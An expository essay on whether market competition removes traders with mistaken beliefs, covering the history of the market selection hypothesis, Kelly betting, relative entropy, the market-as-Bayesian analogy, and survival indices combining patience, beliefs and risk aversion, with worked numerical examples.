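# Whether competition removes mistaken beliefs from markets and multi-agent systems

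## The claim that markets remove mistaken beliefs, and what it assumes

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets shift wealth to traders with more accurate beliefs until those beliefs set prices. Economists have used it since the mid-twentieth century to explain how a market could price assets well even when many of its traders are wrong.

A daily bet between two traders shows the mechanism. Each trader starts with 100 dollars, and every day they bet on whether it will rain the next day. The true chance of rain is 60 per cent. One trader believes this, while the other puts the chance at 40 per cent. They can buy a contract that pays a dollar if it rains and another that pays a dollar if it stays dry. Every day, each trader spends all her money on the two contracts, dividing it in proportion to her belief. On the first day both contracts cost 50 cents. The accurate trader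 spends 60 dollars on rain and 40 on dry weather, which leaves her with 120 dollars if it rains and 80 if it does not. The other trader is left with 80 dollars if it rains and 120 if it does not.

A dry first day therefore costs the accurate trader money. But rain comes more often, and after 100 days with 60 rainy ones she holds about 3,300 times as much as her rival. The price of the rain contract is always the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth, so by then it has risen to almost exactly 60 cents. The mistaken trader still believes the chance of rain is 40 per cent, but she has too little money left to affect the price much.

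Economists care whether markets remove mistaken beliefs because most of their models assume that investors hold correct ones. The assumption is hard to give up. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that if investors only act optimally on whatever beliefs they happen to have, theory can predict little about asset prices. If competition removed the influence of investors with mistaken beliefs, that would justify the assumption for the market as a whole, even though individuals violate it. The same question applies to trading algorithms. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, ask which learning algorithms would keep their wealth when competing with one another, now that automated trading dominates stock exchanges.

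### Who argued what

The idea began with an argument about firms in Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian observed that "maximize profits" does not tell a firm what to do when every action has a range of possible outcomes. He proposed a test based on results instead, in which firms that realize positive profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led them there. In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road that is can predict where the remaining travellers will be, even though none of them planned their route.

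This is a weaker claim than the one economists later took from it. A firm only has to beat its actual competitors, and Alchian compared this to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. Selection can only favour what some firm actually tries. He also thought that the more uncertain the world, the more likely profits were to go to the adventurous and lucky instead of the careful. His argument does not involve investors' beliefs about asset payoffs. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's paper, traces his interest in uncertainty to his work on military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation. It also describes how evolutionary economists value the paper as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximization. To support profit maximization, the argument needs an extra step, which Stephen Enke supplied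 in 1951. In Blume and Easley's account, Enke argued that where firms compete actively, those that beat their competitors in the long run will be the ones that come close to maximizing profits.

Milton Friedman made two related arguments in 1953. The first was that a business prospers and gains the resources to expand if its behaviour happens to match profit maximization. Other businesses lose resources and can keep going only with outside money, so economists may treat the surviving firms as if they maximized profit. The second was about speculators. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets* (2010) quotes his remark that calling speculation destabilizing is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money". He reasoned that speculators in general destabilize a price only if on average they sell when it is low and buy when it is high.

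Economists applied the argument to asset prices in the 1960s, and Blume and Easley quote the two main passages. Paul Cootner wrote in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average "would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight", and so bring the price closer to the true value. Eugene Fama argued in 1965 that sophisticated traders can recognize when a share price is above its intrinsic value and, if there are enough of them, can prevent a bubble. Fama's argument is only indirectly about selection, because his traders correct the price with money they already have rather than with wealth gained from accurate forecasts, as in Cootner's.

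Specialists are inconsistent about how much credit Friedman deserves for the hypothesis that asset markets select for rational investors. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, call the usual attribution to him incorrect, but a year later their dictionary entry listed him beside Fama and Cootner as arguing for it. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, says that Alchian and Friedman first articulated it. Friedman's own passages favour the sceptical view. His argument about firms involves selection but not beliefs about assets, and his remark about speculators says that they lose money but not that their losses change who sets the price. Cootner's argument requires both passages and a further step that Friedman did not spell out.

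### What counts as a mistaken belief

A belief here means the probabilities that an agent assigns to future events and acts on. A belief is mistaken if those probabilities differ from the probabilities of the process that generates the events.

Bad luck can make a trader with a correct belief lose money, as when the accurate rain trader lost 20 dollars on a dry day. Good luck can also mislead, and for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A long record of being ahead is therefore not informative without knowing how many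 people started.

Massari makes the distinction between skill and luck precise by comparing the probability that a trader's beliefs gave to the events so far with the probability that the true process gave to them. A trader is skilled if the ratio of the first to the second stays above zero in the long run on almost every path that events could take. She is lucky if the ratio would normally fall to zero but doesn't on the path that events actually take. For example, if 1,024 traders are each certain of a different sequence of ten fair coin tosses, one of them will be right on every toss, although each had only a 1 in 1,024 chance. With finitely many traders and endless tosses, the chance that any of them stays lucky is zero, so most of the theory can ignore luck in the long run.

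Missing information is different from a mistaken belief. A forecaster without today's satellite picture may give a 30 per cent chance of rain on a set of days, and it may then rain on 30 per cent of them. A colleague with the picture will do better on each day, but the first forecaster has made no mistake given what she knows. She also has a good reason to change her mind when she sees her colleague trade, while a trader who simply holds a different opinion does not. This makes selection for better information a harder problem than selection for better beliefs. Blume and Easley note that, in the extreme case where prices reveal everything the informed traders know, superior information gives them no advantage.

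Unusual preferences can look like odd beliefs too. A farmer who would lose her harvest to rain may pay 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it rains, even if she agrees with everyone else that the chance of rain is 60 per cent, because the contract insures her against the loss. To keep such motives out of the price, Blume and Easley assume in much of their analysis that the total amount of goods never varies, so events affect only who gets what. Then, if all traders hold correct beliefs, a contract's price equals the true probability of its event, which gives "correct price" a clear meaning.

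### Contracts, wealth and survival

The two rain contracts are Arrow securities, which are assets that pay one unit if a named event occurs and nothing otherwise. A market is complete if agents can bet on every event they may disagree about, and incomplete otherwise. A market can be complete without trading Arrow securities directly if agents can combine other assets to get the same payoffs. Suppose next year brings either a boom or a slump, a share pays 2 in a boom and 1 in a slump, and a bond pays 1 either way. Buying the share and selling the bond yields 1 in a boom and 0 in a slump, the same payoff as an Arrow security on the boom.

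An agent's wealth share is her fraction of all the wealth in the market. Her discount factor, a number between zero and one, measures how much she values consumption next period relative to consumption now, and is higher for more patient agents. In the simplest models it also determines how much she saves. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 spends 5 per cent of her wealth each period and invests the rest.

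An agent vanishes if her share of wealth or consumption goes to zero, and dominates if it goes to one. Definitions of survival differ. For Blume and Easley, a trader survives if she does not vanish, which requires only that her consumption keeps returning above some positive level, however long the gaps. Easley and colleagues require that her wealth share eventually stay above a fixed positive level. The difference matters when two traders are equally wrong. Suppose they bet on a fair coin, and the first believes the probability of heads is 40 per cent while the second believes it is 60 per cent. Each head multiplies the ratio of the second trader's wealth to the first's by one and a half, and each tail divides it by the same amount. The ratio has no trend, but it keeps swinging so widely that each trader repeatedly goes from holding nearly all the wealth to holding almost none. Both traders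 survive under Blume and Easley's definition, but under the stricter one they neither survive nor vanish.

### Seven premises

The rain example works because it meets seven conditions.

1. Agents bet on their beliefs and reinvest what they win. Wealth can follow accuracy only if beliefs decide where the money goes and gains carry over to the next bet. Easley and colleagues show that a trader who wants the fastest expected growth of her wealth will do this anyway, by putting into each Arrow security a fraction of her wealth equal to the probability of its event as she sees it.
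2. Agents save alike and bear risk alike. Otherwise a trader with worse beliefs could get ahead by spending less, or by taking risks that pay better on average.
3. Agents can bet on everything they disagree about. A mistake that no contract covers costs its holder nothing.
4. Agents who lose wealth soon lose influence. The claim is about prices as well as fortunes, and Massari cites models in which mistaken traders lose their whole share and still affect prices for good.
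5. Some agent has a correct model or learns one. Selection can only rank the beliefs that are present. An agent who learns within a misspecified model, a set of hypotheses that leaves out the true one, will not supply the missing belief however much data she sees.
6. Beliefs do not change the events or other agents' behaviour. If they did, the movement of wealth could itself alter which belief was the most accurate. Firms have a similar problem, since their relative profits depend on prices and prices depend on which firms hold the capital; Blume and Easley report that inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones.
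7. Agents' errors differ. Wealth moves only between people who disagree, and if both rain traders had believed 40 per cent, the price would have stayed at 40 cents and neither would have gained or lost a cent.

The last condition is partly a matter of degree. If one accurate trader starts with 1 per cent of the wealth, and the many other traders all put the chance of rain at 40 per cent, she needs about eight weeks of daily bets to own half the wealth at the average rate in the rain example. Until she has a sizeable share, the price stays close to their mistaken estimate. With one bet a year, the same process would take more than half a century.

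Theorists have proved versions of the claim under conditions similar to some on this list. Blume and Easley (2010) summarize these results in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*. The claim holds in complete markets where agents share a discount factor and total consumption stays bounded. It can fail when markets are incomplete, when consumption grows too quickly, or when patience and beliefs are correlated.

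### Averaging, selection and learning from prices

A price can be accurate even when selection has no effect. Blume and Easley distinguish three ways a market can produce a good prediction. It can average its traders' beliefs, whose errors may cancel out. It can select among traders, as in the rain example. Or traders can learn by treating the price as evidence of what others know and revising their own beliefs.

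Averaging and selection can even work against each other. If the true chance of rain is still 60 per cent and two equally wealthy traders believe it is 90 and 30 per cent, the first day's price is 60 cents, which is correct even though both traders are badly wrong. The trader who believes 90 per cent bets only a tenth of her wealth on dry weather, so she loses heavily on the four days in ten that are dry. After 100 days, 60 of them rainy, the other trader is about 150,000 times richer and the price is close to 30 cents. Selection has favoured the belief nearer to the truth (by relative entropy, the measure of distance that matters for wealth), but it has moved the price from correct to wrong. In their own betting model, Blume and Easley find that selection cannot make the market do better in the long run than its best-informed trader. Averaging can, as long as the traders who err in each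 direction keep enough wealth.

Traders can correct their beliefs by learning from prices, without any transfer of wealth. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 40 per cent chance of happening, and a contract that pays a dollar if it happens is trading at 50 cents. If she concludes that other traders know something she doesn't, she moves her estimate towards 50 per cent and bets less against those with higher estimates. This helps only if the others do know something. If the price reflects a common error, she will adopt that error.

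An accurate market price is therefore weak evidence for selection. Early studies comparing markets with experts mostly found that the market did at least as well, but such comparisons cannot show which of the three processes was responsible. Blume and Easley suspect that traders learning from prices may explain the accuracy of the Iowa Electronic Market, where people bet on elections, at least as much as selection does. They think such learning matters less in large securities markets, where people trade for so many reasons that prices are hard to interpret.

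## How wealth moves from less accurate to more accurate traders

The two rain traders in the opening example each spent all their money on the two contracts, dividing it in proportion to their beliefs. When every trader bets this way, a short calculation shows how wealth moves between them and what kind of accuracy the market rewards.

### The Kelly rule

The betting rule comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), a paper about communication channels. Kelly imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them at even odds. If the wire is always accurate, he should bet all his money on every game, doubling it each time.

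Suppose instead that the wire is right seven times in ten. Betting everything still gives the gambler the highest expected capital, about 29 times his stake after ten games. But a single error ruins him, and his chance of avoiding one for ten games is less than 3 per cent. If he bets 40 per cent of his capital each time, seven wins and three losses leave him with about 2.3 times his stake. Kelly's formula gives 40 per cent as the best fraction here. Kelly showed that a gambler who uses the best fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who uses any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

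The best fraction maximizes the expected logarithm of capital. Repeated bets multiply capital, and logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, whose average per bet approaches its expected value over many bets. Kelly stressed that this reason does not depend on how the gambler values money. Economists reach the same rule by assuming that traders have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of a trader's consumption adds the same amount to her satisfaction.

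To see what the rule implies for a market, take two events, A and B, exactly one of which happens each period. A contract that pays a dollar if A happens costs m, and a contract on B costs 1 − m. A trader believes that A has probability p, and she puts a fraction a of her money into A and the rest into B. Her money grows by a factor of a/m if A happens and (1 − a)/(1 − m) if B happens. She therefore chooses a to maximize

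p ln(a/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − a)/(1 − m)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/a = (1 − p)/(1 − a), so a = p. She therefore divides her money in proportion to her beliefs, whatever the price. As Kelly put it, "the gambler ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!"

A trader who follows this rule spends all her money but risks only part of it. Suppose she has 100 dollars and believes that A has probability 0.8, and the contract on A costs 70 cents. She spends 80 dollars on about 114 A contracts and 20 dollars on about 67 B contracts. Since a contract on A and a contract on B together always pay a dollar, 67 such pairs are worth 67 dollars whatever happens. She is betting only on the other 48 or so A contracts, which cost her 33 dollars. She would risk more if the price were further from her belief, and nothing if the two were equal.

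### From bets to prices and wealth

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, analyze a market where every trader has logarithmic utility and the same discount factor. These traders all save the same fraction of their wealth, so saving does not change anyone's share of the total.

The price comes first. Suppose the traders together invest W dollars. Whichever event happens, its contracts must pay out the whole W, so the market needs W contracts of each kind. Each trader spends a fraction of her money on A equal to her belief in A. Adding up this spending and dividing it by the number of contracts gives the price of A:

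m = r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + …

Here r₁ is the first trader's wealth share, p₁ is her belief, and so on. This is the wealth-weighted average from the rain example, extended to any number of traders.

If A happens, the first trader's share becomes r₁ × p₁/m. If B happens, it becomes r₁ × (1 − p₁)/(1 − m). Her share grows whenever she gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the market did.

One trader's share of wealth is hard to follow over many periods, because the price depends on everyone's wealth and changes each time. Easley and colleagues instead compare two traders. Both buy at the same price, so the price cancels when we divide the first trader's wealth by the second's. Each occurrence of A multiplies this ratio by p₁/p₂, and each occurrence of B multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). Other traders can affect the pair's combined wealth, but not how it is split between them.

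Now let q be the true probability of A. Over many periods A happens in a fraction q of them, so the logarithm of the wealth ratio changes each period by an average of

q ln(p₁/p₂) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)).

This expression is the difference between two numbers, one for each trader. The number for a trader with belief p is the relative entropy of her belief:

I(p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

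The logarithm of the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's drifts at the rate I(p₂) − I(p₁), where I(p₁) and I(p₂) are the two traders' relative entropies. If the first trader's relative entropy is smaller, the wealth ratio grows exponentially in the long run with probability one.

Relative entropy is zero for a correct belief and positive for any other. For small errors it grows roughly with the square of the error, so a trader who halves her error falls behind a trader with correct beliefs about a quarter as fast. It is infinite if a trader gives zero probability to an event that can happen. She bets nothing on that event and loses everything the first time it occurs.

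The same calculation applies to a trader against the market as a whole. At a given price, the logarithm of her wealth share changes by an average of I(m) − I(p), the relative entropy of the price minus that of her belief. A trader with a mistaken belief can therefore gain while the price is further from the truth than her belief is. A trader with a correct belief gains more slowly as the price approaches the truth.

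### An example with a true probability of 0.7

Suppose A has a true probability of 0.7, and a trader who knows this competes with one who doesn't. For several mistaken beliefs, the table gives the relative entropy and the number of periods it takes, at the average rate, for the ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to the correct trader's to fall to a hundredth of its starting value.

| Belief in A | Relative entropy | Periods for a hundredfold fall |
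| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.0823 | 56 |
| 0.60 | 0.0216 | 213 |
| 0.65 | 0.0056 | 818 |
| 0.80 | 0.0282 | 163 |
| 0.90 | 0.1537 | 30 |

These are average rates, so a less accurate trader can be ahead for some time by luck. After 213 periods, the trader who believes 0.6 still has about a 6 per cent chance of being ahead of a correct trader who started with the same wealth.

The beliefs 0.6 and 0.8 both differ from the true probability of A, 0.7, by 0.1, but 0.8 has the larger relative entropy. The trader who believes 0.8 puts only a fifth of her money on B, which happens in three periods out of ten. Each B doubles the wealth of the trader who believes 0.6 relative to hers, and each A reduces it by a quarter. After ten periods with seven As and three Bs, her rival's wealth has risen by about 7 per cent relative to hers.

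If these two are the only traders in the market and start with equal wealth, the first price is 0.7, which is exactly right. Selection then makes the price less accurate, as it did with the rain traders who believed 90 and 30 per cent, because wealth drifts towards the trader who believes 0.6. At the average rate, she has twice her rival's wealth after about 106 periods, when the price is 0.667, and a hundred times as much after about 701, when the price is 0.602.

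In any single run, the price moves erratically because the two traders are almost evenly matched. The trader who believes 0.8 is ahead whenever A has happened in more than about 70.7 per cent of periods, a threshold very close to A's true frequency. Her chance of being ahead is roughly one in three after 701 periods and about 7 per cent after 10,000.

The long-run price is also sensitive to small changes in belief. If the second trader believed 0.78 instead of 0.8, her relative entropy would be 0.0173, lower than her rival's, and the price would end up at 0.78 instead of 0.6. If she believed about 0.789, the two would tie, and Blume and Easley show in *The Market Organism* that the price would then keep returning to near each trader's belief. So a change of about 0.01 in one trader's belief can move the long-run price by almost 0.2, but would hardly change a plain average of the two beliefs.

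*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that selection undoes the benefit of averaging. The loss can be large in practice. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) mentions an online forecasting contest, ProbabilitySports, in which the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7 per cent of the participants. A market that ended up with one participant's belief would do better than that average only if that participant were among the remaining 0.3 per cent.

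The result changes if traders bet more cautiously. Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, a practice known as fractional Kelly betting. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader who stakes half the recommended amount makes the same bet as a full Kelly bettor whose belief is halfway between hers and the market price.

Suppose both traders in the example do this. When the trader who believes 0.6 owns nearly all the wealth, the price is close to 0.6, and the other trader bets as if the probability were 0.7. This is correct, so the other trader starts to recover. Likewise, the trader who believes 0.6 starts to recover when the one who believes 0.8 owns nearly all the wealth. Neither trader is wiped out, and wealth tends back towards a split that puts the price at about 0.7.

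This example works out more neatly than most. Bottazzi and Giachini (2019), in *Far from the madding crowd*, study fractional Kelly traders more generally and find that, outside special cases, prices do not converge to the true probabilities, even on average. A surviving trader's belief can also be as close to the truth as the price, or closer. But betting less than the growth-maximizing amount allows traders with different beliefs to survive together, and their disagreement makes the market more accurate. When several traders survive, the average price approximates the truth with less loss of information than any single trader's belief.

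### The market as a Bayesian learner

The formula for wealth shares is the same as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. A Bayesian starts by giving each of several hypotheses a prior probability. When she sees an event, she multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the event under that hypothesis, then divides each result by their total so that the new probabilities sum to one.

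If A happens, a trader's new wealth share is her old share times the probability she assigned to A, divided by the price. The price is the sum of every trader's share times her probability for A, which is also the total the Bayesian divides by when she updates. Wealth shares therefore correspond to the Bayesian's probabilities, the traders' beliefs to her hypotheses, and the market price to her forecast.

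If the traders who believe 0.6 and 0.8 now have equal wealth and make full Kelly bets, the price starts at 0.7. If A happens, their shares of the wealth become 3/7 and 4/7, and the price rises to 5/7, or about 0.714. A Bayesian who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would give them probabilities of 3/7 and 4/7 after seeing one A, and would also forecast 5/7 for the next period.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth. Each had a fixed belief about an event's probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. In one run, the event occurred in 10 of the first 15 periods. By then, wealth was concentrated among traders whose beliefs were close to two thirds, and its distribution matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who had started with no view about the event's probability and seen the same 15 results. Over 150 periods, the price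 closely followed the observed frequency of the event. The traders' beliefs never changed, so the price moved only because money changed hands.

They also ran simulations in which some traders did not follow the Kelly rule, and found that wealth among the Kelly bettors still moved according to Bayes' rule. This is expected because the price cancels out of the ratio of any two Kelly bettors' wealth, no matter who else helps set it.

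The market's forecasts can still be wrong even though they match Bayes' rule. A Bayesian's prior is supposed to reflect what she knows, but the market's "prior" is the initial distribution of wealth, and rich traders need not know more than poor ones. If none of the traders' beliefs is correct, the market behaves like a Bayesian with a misspecified model. In the example, the Bayesian considers only 0.6 and 0.8 and ends up certain of 0.6, although an equal mixture of the two would have given the right forecast, 0.7, every time.

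### How far a market can fall behind its best trader

The results so far describe the long run and assume that the probability of A never changes. The same wealth formula gives a guarantee that holds after any number of periods and for any sequence of events.

Log loss is a common way to score probability forecasts. For each event, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not, and a lower total is better.

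In each period, a trader's share changes by a factor equal to the probability she gave to what happened, divided by the probability the market gave to it. If one multiplies these factors together over many periods, her final share is

r × e^(L − Lᵢ),

where r is her initial share, L is the market's total log loss and Lᵢ is hers. No trader can own more than the whole market, so this number cannot exceed one. Taking logarithms gives

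L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/r).

The market's total log loss over all periods can exceed a trader's by at most the logarithm of one over her initial share of the wealth. For a trader who starts with a tenth of the wealth, the limit is about 2.3, so after 1,000 periods the market's average loss per period is at most 0.0023 higher than hers. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the events. It also holds if traders change their beliefs from period to period, because the derivation uses only the probability that each trader bet on at the time.

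The guarantee is weak when the accurate trader starts out poor. If she begins with a millionth of the wealth, the limit is about 13.8. In the example with a true probability of 0.7, a market whose price stayed at 0.5 would lose that much to her, on average, in about 168 periods.

The guarantee also compares the market only with its own traders. In the market with the 0.6 and 0.8 traders, the price's total log loss never exceeds the better trader's by more than 0.69. But once the price has settled near 0.6, its log loss is higher than that of a constant forecast of 0.7 by about 0.0216 per period, or more than 21 over 1,000 periods. The bound does not limit this difference because no trader in the market held the 0.7 belief.

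### What happens when gains do not compound

All of these results depend on the first of the seven premises, that traders reinvest what they win. Kelly called reinvestment essential to his theory, along with the ability to vary the amount bet on each outcome.

Kelly illustrated the need to reinvest with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should bet the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected payoff. Losing one week doesn't shrink his later bets, so he has no reason to spread his money across outcomes.

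Under these conditions, an inaccurate forecaster can do just as well as an accurate one. Suppose event A has a true probability of 0.7, and a contract that pays $1 if A happens costs 50 cents. Two gamblers each have a dollar a week to bet. One correctly believes the probability is 0.7, and the other believes it is 0.6. Both think the contract is cheap, so both spend the whole dollar on it, and each makes an average profit of 40 cents a week. The second gambler's error doesn't reduce his profit because his estimate is still above the price.

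If the contract cost 65 cents, the second gambler's error would lead him to bet on B and lose about 14 cents a week on average. But because he would bring another dollar each week, his growing losses would never force him out of the market or reduce his effect on the price.

Compounding does not always favour the better forecaster either, because the growth of a trader's wealth also depends on how she bets. A trader who correctly believes that A has a probability of 0.7 may try to maximize her expected wealth by staking everything on A whenever it costs less than 70 cents. She is ruined the first time B happens, while a Kelly bettor who believes the probability is 0.6 still has money left. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that a Kelly bettor will come to dominate any non-Kelly bettor whose log loss is the same or worse. A Kelly bettor may also take wealth from people who forecast better but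 bet differently, which can make the price less accurate.

Many competitive settings lack the compounding that selection depends on. Easley and colleagues give the examples of advertising auctions and pricing on retail platforms, where researchers often model payoffs as adding up from one period to the next. An algorithm that learns slowly can keep earning a profit there without risk of extinction. They expect something like the market result to return if past performance affects what an agent can do next, for instance through its budget. An inaccurate bidding program will keep operating if the advertiser gives it the same budget every month, but its budget will gradually shrink if the advertiser bases it on last month's profit.

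## Patience, risk aversion and growth: when accuracy does not decide survival

In the market of Kelly bettors, everyone had logarithmic utility and was equally patient. An early result suggested that other attitudes to risk could be enough to let traders with less accurate beliefs get ahead. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders follow the same savings rule, those who bet by the Kelly rule end up with everything. If nobody bets this way, the most accurate traders may not win. In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, which recounts this result, Sandroni (2000) found that the problem disappears when traders choose how much to save. Among traders with the same discount factor, the accurate ones then drive out the rest.

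A person's marginal utility is the value to her of a little extra consumption. Her relative risk aversion is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when her consumption rises by 1 per cent. It equals 1 for logarithmic utility and is higher for more cautious people.

Suppose event A has a true probability of 0.7, and a trader with logarithmic utility who believes it is 0.6 owns nearly all the wealth, so the price of A is close to 0.6. A small trader knows the true probability, but her relative risk aversion is only 0.4, so she puts about 82 per cent of her savings into A, more than the 70 per cent she would bet under the Kelly rule. Both traders have a discount factor of 0.9, which leads the large trader to save 90 per cent of her wealth each period. If the small trader also saved 90 per cent, her oversized bets would make her wealth shrink relative to the large trader's by about 2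 per cent a period on average, and she would vanish despite being right. But she finds the bets so attractive that she saves about 97 per cent, and her relative wealth grows by about 5 per cent a period on average.

### Why only patience and beliefs matter when resources are bounded

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a more general result for every complete market in which total consumption stays between two fixed positive limits. Trade in such a market leads to an efficient allocation, meaning one where no trader can gain unless another loses. The proof starts from the fact that every efficient allocation maximizes some weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities.

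Let λ₁ be the first trader's weight in that sum, β₁ her discount factor, c₁ her consumption in period t, and u′₁(c₁) her marginal utility. Let P₁ be the probability that her beliefs gave to the whole history of events up to period t. Efficiency requires that, after every possible history, the product

λ₁ × β₁ᵗ × P₁ × u′₁(c₁)

equal the corresponding product for every other trader. If one trader's product were higher, shifting a little consumption to her in that period and history would raise the weighted sum. Setting the products for two traders equal and rearranging gives

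u′₁(c₁) / u′₂(c₂) = (λ₂/λ₁) × (β₂/β₁)ᵗ × (P₂/P₁).

The first trader's marginal utility therefore rises relative to the second's if she is less patient or gave a lower probability to what happened.

Now suppose A has the same true probability in every period. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of periods in which A happens approaches that probability. The logarithm of P₂/P₁ then grows at an average rate of I(p₁) − I(p₂), the same difference in relative entropy that governs wealth among Kelly bettors. If we take the logarithm of the whole equation and divide by t, the weights drop out, because ln(λ₂/λ₁) is a constant and t keeps growing. In the long run,

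(1/t) × ln(u′₁(c₁)/u′₂(c₂)) → [ln β₂ − I(p₂)] − [ln β₁ − I(p₁)].

If the right-hand side is positive, the ratio of the first trader's marginal utility to the second's grows without limit. The second trader can never consume more than the total, which has an upper limit, so her marginal utility cannot fall below some positive number. The first trader's marginal utility must therefore go to infinity, which means her consumption goes to zero.

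The proof's only assumptions about utility are that each trader values extra consumption less as she gets more of it, and that her marginal utility rises without limit as her consumption approaches zero. Risk aversion affects how quickly a losing trader's consumption falls, but not whether she vanishes. When her marginal utility doubles, her consumption halves if her relative risk aversion is 1, but falls by only 16 per cent if it is 4.

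In their dictionary entry, Blume and Easley explain this more intuitively. A trader who believes that A has probability 0.6 is certain that, over an endless run of periods, A will happen 60 per cent of the time. She is willing to give up everything she would have consumed in histories where the frequency settles at 70 per cent, because she thinks they are impossible. A trader who believes 0.7 makes the opposite trade. A complete market allows both trades, so only the trader with the correct belief keeps her claims on the histories that can occur. Even a very cautious trader will make such a trade, since she sees no risk in it.

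### The survival index

The quantity in each pair of square brackets is a trader's survival index:

s = ln β − I(p).

Blume and Easley show that any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes with probability one. The theorem does not cover traders who tie for the highest index, and it can fail in incomplete markets.

The index puts patience and accuracy on the same scale, so a trader can make up for a mistaken belief by being more patient. The table compares three traders when the true probability of A is 0.7.

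| Belief in A | Discount factor | ln β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.022 | −0.032 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | −0.041 | 0 | −0.041 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | −0.030 | 0 | −0.030 |

The mistaken trader, whose discount factor is 0.99, outlasts a correct trader whose discount factor is 0.96. If both have logarithmic utility, the correct trader gains about 2.2 per cent a period on the mistaken trader through better bets, but loses about 3.1 per cent because she spends 4 per cent of her wealth each period while the mistaken trader spends 1 per cent. The mistaken trader loses to a correct trader whose discount factor is 0.97, and the break-even value is about 0.969. Believing 0.6 therefore harms the mistaken trader's long-run prospects as much as a fall in discount factor from 0.99 to 0.969.

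If total consumption is constant and one trader has the highest index, that trader survives and the price of A converges to her belief. In a market with only the mistaken trader and the correct trader whose discount factor is 0.96, the price converges to the mistaken trader's belief of 0.6.

Blume and Easley's index also applies when the probability of an event depends on what happened before. Suppose A has a probability of 0.85 after an A and 0.35 after a B, so that it still happens in 70 per cent of periods. The index then averages the relative entropy of a trader's forecasts after an A and after a B, weighted by how often each occurs. A trader who always gives A a probability of 0.7 has the overall frequency right, but her average relative entropy is about 0.12, which is a larger handicap than believing 0.5 when A has a constant probability of 0.7.

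### Growing economies

The proof for bounded economies fails if total consumption grows forever. The second trader's marginal utility can then fall towards zero as she gets richer, so a rising ratio of marginal utilities no longer means that the first trader is disappearing. Growth also makes risk aversion part of the survival index.

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studies investors who may be wrong about the average growth rate of the economy. Let μ be the true average growth rate of total consumption, σ the standard deviation of its yearly growth, and m the rate an investor believes in. Her relative risk aversion is γ, whatever her level of consumption. She discounts the future at the rate ρ, which equals −ln β. Yan's survival index is

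ρ + γ(μ − σ²/2) + ½((m − μ)/σ)².

This index is the sum of an investor's handicaps, so the investor with the lowest index survives. The middle term is her relative risk aversion multiplied by the long-run growth rate of total consumption, which is slightly below μ because of random variation. The last term is the relative entropy of her belief per year.

Differences in risk aversion can affect who survives even in an economy that grows by exactly 2 per cent a year, with no uncertainty and no disagreement. As investors get richer along with the economy, marginal utility falls by about 6 per cent a year for one with a relative risk aversion of 3, and by about 4 per cent for one with a relative risk aversion of 2. Extra future consumption is therefore worth less to the first investor, so she spends more now and saves less. Over time the second investor's share of consumption approaches one.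 Blume and Easley point out that "risk aversion" is a misleading name here, since the effect occurs without any risk. In ordinary expected utility, one number describes both how much a person dislikes risk and how reluctant she is to let her consumption vary over time.

A small difference in preferences can outweigh a lasting error. Suppose that average growth is 2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and that two investors are equally patient. One knows the true average and has a relative risk aversion of 3. The other believes it is 1.5 per cent and has a relative risk aversion of 2.5. Leaving out ρ, which they share, the first investor's index is 0.0576 and the second's is 0.0558. Because her index is lower, the second investor ends up with nearly all the consumption, although she never corrects her mistake. Her error adds only 0.0078 to her index because it is small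 compared with the yearly variation in growth. Even an estimate of average growth from 64 years of data would have a standard error of half a percentage point, as large as her mistake.

Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, shows that when one investor survives in this way, the interest rate and the reward for bearing risk approach the values they would have if she were the only investor in the economy. In the example, her pessimism would raise the expected extra return per unit of standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.225. An economist who assumed that only investors with correct beliefs had survived would have to explain the high returns on risky assets by something other than pessimism.

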